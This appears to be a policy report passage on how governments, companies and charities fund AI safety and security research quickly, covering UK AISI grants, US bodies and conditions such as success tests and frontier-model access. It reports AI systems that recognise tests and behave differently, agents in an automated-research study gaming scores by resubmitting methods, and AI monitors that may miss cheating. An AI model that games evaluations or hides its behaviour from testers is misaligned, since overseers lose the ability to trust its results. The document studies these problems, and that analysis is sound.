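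Researchers at Calif, a security firm taking part in Patch the Planet, began examining PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026. On 11 August they reported a flaw that attackers could exploit, and PHP's developers confirmed four days later that the attack worked, according to the firm's timeline in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). The repair took another 67 days because it required major changes to the core of PHP. A few more engineers, funded in 2024, might have finished the repair before it became urgent.

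The next problem was getting people to install the repair. It covers PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Tom's Hardware reports that 73 per cent of installations were running versions that were no longer supported. Their owners had to move to a newer version, which can break old websites, or protect their sites another way. Some organisations are slow to install even ordinary updates. An ARPA-H official said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

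Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Cloudflare had turned on an interim filter for all its customers about nine hours before the announcement, which protected many sites without their owners doing anything. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. The PHP Foundation said a few days later that it knew of no successful attack, while Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly. They may have been counting different things, since most attempts presumably failed.

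The cyber clause in US urgent-needs law might have covered emergency work on military servers, but most of the vulnerable servers belonged to owners outside the military. A government that wanted to help those owners would have done better to pay engineers to visit hospitals and councils than to fund another search for flaws.

### The rush to new encryption

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. It urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call in a joint statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

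Nobody published the discoveries, so it remained unclear how urgent the danger was. The NSA called the threat "significant", but a second statement it signed with CISA and the White House's cyber office said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to *'Do not ignore this'* (2026).

The remedy was much clearer than the threat, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had opened a public competition for new methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. The companies asked everyone to adopt those standards, so no funder had to discover anything first. The work is to find every place where an organisation uses the old methods and replace them without breaking anything. American and British officials aim to finish by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies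 call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Past experience suggests this is ambitious. Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells help with such changes, cites NIST as saying that an earlier change of encryption standard took 23 years.

A published standard can still be broken, and then it is no longer a known solution. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break a method that was still a candidate in NIST's competition. Days before the December warnings, Anthropic reported that its models had found a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use, and Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available, but it said the result lowered its long-term confidence in that mathematics. The company recommended continuing the move to post-quantum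 cryptography with hybrid systems, which use old and new methods together, and with software that can switch methods quickly, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Urge Companies to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

### Where quick updates do not help

An update can protect the messages people send tomorrow, but not the ones a spy copied yesterday. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in order to read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Suppose that data must stay secret for x years, that replacing the encryption takes y years, and that attackers will be able to break the old method in z years. Some secrets will be exposed if:

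x + y > z

If a hospital must keep medical records private for 30 years and needs five years to change its encryption, its current encryption must stay secure for at least 35 years. Otherwise, the hospital should already have started the change, because a later update cannot make up for the delay.

Updates can also cause damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many computers could no longer start properly and needed repair by hand. Companies often reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first. This works if the fault appears quickly and the first failures are tolerable, but it does not protect against a single irreversible failure.

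Repeated testing fails in a different way when a system can detect a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Drivers had no reason to complain, and repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more good results. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars.

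DARPA's contest did not have this difficulty, because a flawed program generally crashes on the same input whether or not it is being tested. A few of the planted flaws were less predictable, so the organisers ran each proof up to 100 times. If a contest tested an AI system that could recognise the contest, a good score might reflect only how the system behaves in contests.

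## Fast funding routes for AI safety research

Researchers who want to know whether an AI system is safe or has merely recognised that it is being tested can apply for money from a few governments, charities and AI companies. Britain has run three AI safety grant programmes through AISI, and called the first "fast grants". Nobody has published an evaluation of their results, so the evidence is mostly about who got the money and how long it took.

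### Eight months for a fast grant

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the £8.5 million Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants on 22 May 2024. "Systemic" safety means protecting the systems that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and power networks, as well as improving the AI models themselves. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) says the aim was to start this research "before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed". Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* quotes AISI as saying that applying "should be fast and easy".

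The UK government opened the call for applications in October, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* gives the rest of the planned timetable.

| Step | Date | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 22 May 2024 | 0 |
| Applications open | 15 October 2024 | 146 |
| Applications close | 26 November 2024 | 188 |
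| Shortlist due | Mid-December 2024 | About 207 |
| Final decision due | Mid-January 2025 | About 238 |
| Grants due to start | 5 February 2025 | 259 |

The plan allowed 71 days from the deadline to the start of work, which is quick for a public research funder. Successful applicants to NIAID, the American institute for infectious diseases, usually wait 8 to 20 months after the deadline. But a researcher who read the announcement in May 2024 and had a proposal ready would still have waited eight and a half months for the money. Five of those months passed before the call opened, so faster review could not have shortened that part of the wait.

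AISI published the list of winners sometime between mid-February and 25 April 2025. It may have missed the planned start or let the projects begin before naming them.

The review was thorough for such small grants, which were worth up to £200,000 each for a year. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. A panel of experts assessed those 82, and AISI chose the final 20, so it used at least seven reviewers for every grant it made. AISI saved time mainly by postponing work, such as by requiring a detailed budget only from shortlisted applicants.

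Most of the winners study how to use AI safely in a particular setting. They include projects on judges who use AI agents, synthetic data for self-driving cars, disinformation during security incidents, and smart glasses and other wearables that threaten privacy. A few are closer to alignment research, such as an Oxford project on certifying agents that operate a computer. The programme therefore shows more about how quickly a government can fund AI safety in general than about whether it can make progress on a problem with no known solution.

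The projects should have finished in early 2026. AISI could learn about its funding choices by comparing the 20 winners with the 62 applicants who reached the shortlist and lost. If most of the 62 did their research without a grant, the grants changed little. The comparison would be weaker evidence than the Air Force study of firms that narrowly won or missed an award, because the groups are small and AISI did not simply fund the highest-scoring applications. It would still cost very little, since AISI already has the applicants' names.

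The first phase used at most £4 million of the £8.5 million. AISI had promised later rounds with larger awards, but its grants page from about mid-2025 lists no second phase.

### Two timetables for one fund

On 5 March 2025 the government opened the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme for research on AI security, according to *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* by DSIT, the science and technology ministry that includes AISI. The fund offered between £50,000 and £200,000 to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. Its priorities included preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping humans able to monitor AI systems and intervene.

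Applicants first sent AISI an expression of interest. If AISI liked it, one of its researchers helped them improve the full application. AISI could therefore start with a loose description of the problem, as the American military does when it drafts a statement of work with bidders. However, a researcher who has helped write a proposal is no longer an independent judge of it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two very different timetables, one in *Grants*, on its own site, and the other in *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), on the government's central grants site.

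| Stage | AISI's own site | Central grants site |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 2 to 4 weeks | Within 12 weeks |
| Completing the full application | Typically 2 weeks | Agreed case by case |
| Funding decision | Within 4 weeks | Within 12 weeks |
| First meeting or start, after signing | Within 2 weeks | Within 4 weeks |
| Payment | Monthly, in arrears | At the end of the project |

The first timetable adds up to 8 to 10 weeks before a decision. The second allows 24 weeks, plus the time needed to complete the application. AISI's own site was advertising a webinar in June 2025, so the shorter times may have been promised later, or the two sites may have been inconsistent. Neither timetable shows how long applicants actually waited.

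The difference in payment matters as much as the difference in speed. Under the stricter terms, a team with a £200,000 grant might have to finance a whole year of work and then wait for AISI to approve its final report. A large university can do that, but a small nonprofit may not be able to pay its staff. For researchers, this combines the drawbacks of push and pull funding. They have to find the money in advance, as they would for a prize, but can't earn more than their costs. As exceptions, AISI could pay in stages under the stricter terms and make one payment in advance under the looser ones.

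Applicants also had to show that the research would not happen without the grant. This condition is sensible but hard to check, as it was for the founders of Fast Grants.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's third programme, the Alignment Project, is the one that deals directly with alignment. The government launched it on 30 July 2025 and announced the first 60 awards on 20 February 2026, just under seven months later. These totalled £27 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, or about £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and some teams could also get computing power and regular advice from AISI's researchers.

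*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that over 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in thirteen succeeded. Having so many applications lets a funder be selective, but writing them takes up time that researchers could spend on research. If each of the 740 unsuccessful applications took ten working days to write, together they took more than 30 years of researchers' time. A short first stage, like the one ARPA-E uses, reduces this time because most applicants are eliminated before they have written much.

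The money came from a coalition that includes British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, several charities, and the AI companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It said its money would not influence the selection and would pay for more of the projects AISI had already vetted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

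Paying for the next projects on a list that another funder has reviewed is a good way to spend money quickly, because the donor does not have to write a call, recruit experts or read 800 proposals. OpenAI announced its contribution one day before AISI announced the awards, although the two had presumably been negotiating for some time. The drawback is that the first funder's mistakes also affect what the donor pays for. If AISI's reviewers shared a wrong assumption, OpenAI's money would have gone to more projects that depend on it.

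AISI seems to have tried to avoid that by funding projects that draw on mathematics, economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography as well as computer science. OpenAI said it contributed for a similar reason, to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems. But projects in different fields can still depend on the same assumption. An economist and a cryptographer may both assume that people will be able to specify what they want from an AI system, and both projects will fail if people can't.

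A small field also makes it difficult to find judges with no stake in the outcome. The project's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, and one of the winners is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. Bengio presumably took no part in that decision, and LawZero may well have deserved the grant. But a funder that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant would lose many of the people best able to judge the proposals. The companies also have a stake, since they help pay for research that might show their own products to be unsafe. AISI's control over the selection offers some protection.

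As of late 2026, most of the projects have been running for less than a year, so it is too early to evaluate them. Evaluating them will also be hard later. AISI can count papers and check whether AI companies have adopted any of the methods, but neither would show that a method will work on systems more capable than their overseers.

### The second round

When DSIT announced the awards in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer. But according to a later statement on the project's site, AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The statement didn't include a reason, but a lack of interest is an unlikely explanation because the first round had attracted far more applicants than AISI could fund.

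Waiting for the next funding round can take longer than the funding decision itself. Suppose a funder takes ten weeks to decide but has only one deadline a year. A researcher whose idea comes at a random time will wait six months on average for the deadline, and more than eight months in all. A fund that is always open could take seven months over each decision and still be faster on average. The Challenge Fund was better designed in this respect, because its promised times ran from the day each applicant submitted a proposal.

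An unpredictable gap between awards is even worse. University researchers hire people on contracts of two or three years, and a team that narrowly missed an award in February might have kept a promising postdoctoral researcher on until the summer if it had known it could apply again then. NIH is slow, but its deadlines recur every year, so applicants can plan around them.

### The British package of October 2026

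The government offered much more money that autumn, most of it by other routes. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million for research, technical standards and testing AI systems. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI received £240 million, twice that amount, in the June 2025 spending review. The Treasury did not say how much of the new money, if any, AISI would give outside researchers in grants.

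The package also enlarged a purchasing scheme run by Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies. The scheme began on 31 August 2026 with £100 million, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Government departments set a problem, and small British companies compete for a contract to solve it. The winners keep their intellectual property and can get some of the money in advance, which removes the difficulty the Challenge Fund's terms created for small organisations. Sovereign AI's staff, the departments and independent technical experts assess the bids.

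In a press release on 24 October, before the Budget, the Treasury put the increase in funding for this scheme at £60 million. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, put it at £80 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026), published after the Budget. Two other figures support the £80 million. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget gave Sovereign AI as a whole an extra £140 million, which is the £60 million promised for its investment fund plus £80 million for the purchasing scheme. In December the government put the scheme's total at £180 million, which is the original £100 million plus £80 million. The most likely explanation is that the government added £20 million between the press release and the Budget, though it has not said so.

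One of the first four competitions is about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks companies for an "evidence-based" way to help security chiefs manage the risks of a particular agent in a particular setting, or to reduce those risks through design, monitoring and controls. Companies can choose the method, but they have to guess how much evidence is enough because the published summary sets no level of risk that a solution must reach.

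The competition on computing costs produced a much clearer target. One of its winners, a company called Doubleword, aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, which a government engineer will be able to measure. Its £2 million contract runs for 18 months. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced this contract on 2 December 2026, along with a £3.1 million contract for Arondite, a defence company that is extending software the armed forces already use. These were the scheme's first two awards, and they came 93 days after the launch and committed less than 3 per cent of the £180 million. Neither is for agent security, and the government has not said when it will choose a winner for that competition.

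Three months is reasonably fast for running a competition and signing a contract, but the scheme accepts only technology that is past early research and ready for a trial in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's fast routes also work best for products that nearly exist. A company with a working monitor for AI agents could apply. The scheme would exclude a university group with a new idea for aligning systems that people cannot check, because the group's work is too early and only companies are eligible.

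The Treasury said the extra money would cover AI security, assurance and safe adoption as well as health. Assurance means independently checking that an AI system does what its supplier claims. The government also plans to develop a British industry of independent assurers, but techUK points out that this plan has no budget of its own. If few assurers exist, companies that build safer agents will have trouble proving to customers that their agents are safer.

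Another £25 million will go to a challenge fund for companies working on AI and cyber security, within a £60 million programme to build automated cyber defences. The Treasury has not published the rules for choosing projects. Results should be easier to judge in cyber security than in alignment, because testers can plant flaws in programs, as DARPA did. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents have gone out of control. Its investigators may find real failures that researchers could use to build better tests, although the unit is not a research fund.

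The package includes one prize, worth £15 million, and the first award will be for health. Hospitals already measure many of the things such a prize might reward. When the Treasury announced the prize, it could report that AI had helped cut the average wait for a follow-up CT scan from 6.3 days to 5.6, but it had no comparable figure for the safety of AI agents.

### A small American centre

The main US federal body for testing the safety of AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, less than a third of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its allocation is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*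 (2026).

The centre was struggling in November 2026. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials might now alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

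CAISSI's main job is testing, so more money for it would not necessarily lead to more grants for outside researchers. Its silence still affects them, because funders need good tests to recognise good research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Evaluators used to check only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake, so evaluators have to examine every step. A well-funded public centre could develop methods for doing this and publish them for every funder to use.

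American academics can apply for NSF's small, quick awards, but these cover every field NSF supports, so AI safety projects have to compete with projects from the rest of science.

### Companies and charities

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, were the best-known private scheme to use the word "fast". They offered $10 million, half of it from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could ask for between $100,000 and $2 million. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of a deadline in February 2024, so applicants would get a decision about three months after the announcement. At the same stage of AISI's first programme, the application forms were not yet available.

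A fast grant can also outlast the team that planned to build on its results. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, a few months after the deadline, though the grantees could still publish their work. OpenAI has not published an evaluation of the grants.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Together with several charitable donors, they promised more than $10 million for independent research, including better ways to test powerful models for dangerous abilities. This fund has no published evaluation of its outcomes either. Reliable tests can help other funders judge many later projects, but the companies whose models would be tested are helping to pay for the tests.

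A shortage of reviewers can limit a fund more than a shortage of money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, received $12 million to give away, but it considers only researchers nominated by established experts because, as it explains in *Grantmaking*, it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. Nomination is quick because someone trustworthy has already done part of the checking, but it favours people the experts know. By contrast, AISI's first programme aimed partly to find groups that AISI knew little about or had underestimated, and this took more than 150 reviewers.

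One of FAR.AI's grants funds research that works around the lack of a test for success. Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, is studying how to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, using games such as chess and Go. Computers already play these games far better than any human, and a researcher can check whether an explanation helps someone predict or choose strong moves. An approach that works for chess may fail for a system that writes software or gives strategic advice, but a small grant can at least fund a test in the easier case.

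Some charities offer facilities as well as money. Until 31 October 2026, applicants to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* could request any combination of grants, office space and computing power. The institute gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The computing power could save an independent researcher more time than a faster grant decision would, because finding computers to run an experiment on might otherwise take months.

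Open Philanthropy, the donor behind FAR.AI's fund, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026 it granted $160 million to a single organisation, Resolution, which is more than four times what AISI's coalition gave to all 60 of its projects. It is too soon to know what the grant has achieved. One very large grant commits money quickly, because the donor has to assess one organisation instead of 800 proposals. But it leaves many decisions about which research to fund for the recipient to make later.

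## When the methods carry over to AI safety research

A government that wants to move quickly on AI safety can copy a good deal from the fast-track funding of vaccines, software contests and armoured vehicles, but only for some of the field's problems. Whether a problem is suitable depends on six conditions: a test for success, varied candidate approaches, enough researchers and computing power, access to frontier models (the most advanced AI systems), a developer or regulator bound to use the result, and a funding cycle shorter than the threat's. Some safety problems already meet most of these conditions, but the central problem of alignment research, getting systems more capable than their testers to act as intended, meets very few.

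### A success test

Some chatbots agree with whatever their users believe, a fault called sycophancy. Researchers can write a few hundred questions in which the user insists on something false, count how often the model agrees, change its training and count again. They can do the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something harmful. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used this approach for software flaws. The counts are imperfect, but a funder can use them to compare two teams.

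Nobody can make such a count for a system more capable than its testers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, explains why. Researchers need to know whether the system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a staged conversation, and then judge what that implies. Experts disagree about these judgements and have no known correct answers to check them against. In most sciences a later experiment exposes the mistake, but here it may not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

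Bowkis and colleagues think people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. Today's models are fairly easy to catch because they often state their bad intentions in their written reasoning. A method that works on them has passed a real test, but on an easier problem than stronger models would pose.

Even a fairly good test lets through many failures when most approaches do not work. Suppose that one approach in ten works, and that a test passes 90 per cent of the working approaches and 20 per cent of the failing ones. Out of 100 approaches, ten work, and nine of those pass. Of the 90 that fail, 18 also pass. That makes 27 passes, of which only nine are approaches that work:

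P(works, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

The table shows how this one-in-three chance changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that an approach that passes really works |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| The test passes only 5% of failing approaches | 67% |
| The approach also passes a second, independent test of the same quality | 69% |
| The second test has exactly the same blind spots as the first | 33% |
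| Only one approach in 100 works | 4% |
| Teams may try each approach five times, with luck deciding each result separately | 14% |

A second test doubles the funder's confidence if the two tests are independent, but adds nothing if both miss the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the second case and imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, together they provide little more evidence than one paper would.

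When a system is more capable than its testers, the funder also can't measure the 20 per cent, the share of failing approaches that pass the test. Measuring it requires a collection of approaches known to fail. DARPA's organisers planted their own flaws, and alignment researchers can deliberately train a weak model to misbehave and check whether a test catches it. But nobody has a collection of systems known to fool their testers, so an approach that passes could have a one-in-three chance of success or, if the test catches no failures, one in eleven.

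### Ten failures that researchers could score

A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme shows how fast research can go when results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and leaks of private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

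The score was a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They then tried the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and tested them with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

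The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on the hidden benchmarks, and in Petri they nearly always did better than the untrained model. When the agents had only one benchmark to aim at, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a funder could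 afford the extra attempts.

Some agents cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, as in the last row of the table above. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor was also an AI model, so it may have missed some cheating.

The study provides little direct evidence about problems without such targets. An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Adding "well-characterized" was an important correction, because other people had already identified these failures and built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no target when a failure is new or unknown.

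In an experiment closer to the central problem, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This brought the early version's Petri score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore help to align a stronger one when there is a separate way to measure the result. The experiment does not cover a model that behaves well in Petri because it has recognised the test, although Chen and colleagues did reject methods that made the model more aware of being tested.

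Using the same agents on problems without a score could make matters worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to win human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. The agents could then produce a persuasive safety assessment that is wrong, even if none of them intends to deceive anyone.

If a cheap agent can look for a fix once a benchmark exists, public funders will usually do more good by paying people to find new failures and turn them into benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to start on the harder problems. Researchers could choose questions that an expert can answer but a layperson cannot, then see whether a method for checking AI systems helps the layperson reach the expert's answer. The test is indirect, because the layperson stands in for a human overseeing a more capable system, but a funder can score it today using the expert's answers.

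### Varied approaches

Chen's agents tried hundreds of methods, but these were of only a few kinds. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same basic technique, and on power seeking 95 per cent did. This did no visible harm, because the scores kept rising and the agents could switch if another technique did better. Without a score, nobody will notice that the favourite technique has stopped working, so a funder needs a variety of techniques from the start.

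The Alignment Project seems to have found some projects that could be useful even if others fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners. LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford scientists are working on a training method with more predictable results. The economists' work could still be useful if the Stanford method failed.

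Variety is thus one of the easier conditions to meet for alignment, at least on paper.

### Researchers and computing power

Fixing a specified failure can take very little computing power. Each of the agents' attempts used one chip for half an hour. The central problem needs skills that few people have. Safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five big AI companies in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and less than 1 per cent at one of them.

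Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimates that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment research. Fox, who works at a Berlin think tank, proposes a Global Alignment Fund. He calculates that the world total would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries each gave the fund 1 per cent of their public research spending.

The field probably couldn't use so much money quickly. Fox's figures work out to roughly $3.5 billion a year, enough for nearly 6,000 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. In that project's first round, AISI shortlisted only 101 applications. A much larger fund would attract more applicants, but in its first years it would probably pay for a lot of weak projects. Governments would waste less by increasing funding gradually and paying to train new researchers first.

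Computing power is a problem for only some projects. Amazon offered the Alignment Project's grantees up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project. Shared equally among 60 projects, this would be about £83,000 each, which pays for many experiments on small models but is far too little to train a frontier model. A mathematician working on theory may not need any credits.

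### Access to frontier models

A researcher who studies jailbreaks can usually work by sending prompts to a company's model, and the AI Security Institute can give grantees credits to pay for this. A researcher looking for signs of deception inside a model needs its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Chen and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download for most of their experiments. This is sensible when small models fail in the same way as large ones, but some failures may appear only in the most capable systems.

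Companies have good reasons to guard those weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* warns that a government centre holding them would become a target for foreign spies. The memo recommends a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. The facility would need only a few hundred advanced chips, but experts would first have to do new research on how to protect it.

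Even when researchers have excellent access to a company, the public may see little of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information and that, according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. A public funder should agree with the company on what researchers may publish before they start, because the company has less reason to allow publication once it has seen the results.

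### Somebody bound to use the result

Even without government help, AI companies will fix failures that annoy their customers. They have less reason to pay for protection against failures that would mostly harm other people. The IFP argues that in the worst case, the risk to the public could far exceed what companies gain by preventing it.

The law does little to close this gap. All five companies in Arb Research's table are subject to SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and four follow all or part of a European Union code of practice. These rules mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them. A company can therefore comply while ignoring a better method that someone else discovered with public money.

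In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI asked applicants how others might use their findings but did not require them to name a user. Requiring one, as the US military's section 229 does, would be too much to ask of basic research. A funder could instead ask the companies in its coalition to try any method that passes an agreed test, and to explain in public if they decide not to use it. This would work for specified failures, especially when the fix needs little training data, as with Sonnet 5's best solution for Opus 4.8, which used only about 2,400 training examples. The approach would not work for the central problem, which has no agreed test.

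### A funding cycle shorter than the threat's

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person would take. In 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months.

The Alignment Project took 6.7 months from opening its call to announcing the awards. A further year of research brings the total to 18.7 months. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18.7/4), or about 26, in that time. If models could do two-hour tasks when the call opened, they would be able to do 52-hour tasks when the research ended.

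| Doubling time | Growth before the award | Growth by the end of a one-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.2 times | 26 times |
| 7 months | 1.9 times | 6.4 times |
| 12 months | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |

AISI had planned to be much quicker. In its guidance, it allowed one week to assess the first applications and promised final decisions by 5 to 19 November 2025, at least three months before the public announcement, though winners may have heard earlier. Even if AISI had decided on the day the call opened, task length would have grown eightfold during the year of research. Faster awards would help, but the funder could also pay for shorter projects or let researchers switch to newer models mid-project.

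These calculations use a very uncertain measure. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much more it could do. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer must be able to score them, and that METR timed too few people. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

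METR's work at Anthropic somewhat supports the opposite view. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that its index, too, covers tasks that are easy to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that time is running out. The estimate is too uncertain to support a date, but it is a good reason not to plan as if progress were about to stop.

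Some findings stay valid as tasks get longer. A repaired software flaw stays repaired, and Chen's fixes also worked on larger models. Findings about how to oversee a system are more likely to go out of date, because they depend on what the system can hide. Testing may also get slower, since some failures could appear only after an agent has worked for days.

### Proposals for faster assurance research

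In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, another memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes that the US government choose its funding method based on the technology's maturity. Basic research would get small, quick grants from NSF. Where engineers can set clear milestones, as for a secure data centre, the government could promise to buy the result. A consortium of agencies, companies and universities would use other transaction agreements, with companies providing models and computing power in return for a share of the intellectual property.

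The memo also proposes a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including the grants. Some of the fellows would be researchers who serve fixed terms making NSF's quick awards for AI security. This is a good approach because NSF's own staff hardly used an earlier power to make such grants, and these fellows would have no other duties to put first.

The Federation's plan for a national centre is more expensive. It would expand the small federal testing body, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when the memo appeared, into a centre that would test models, fund research and warn the president of emergencies. This would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, plus $67 million to $155 million a year.

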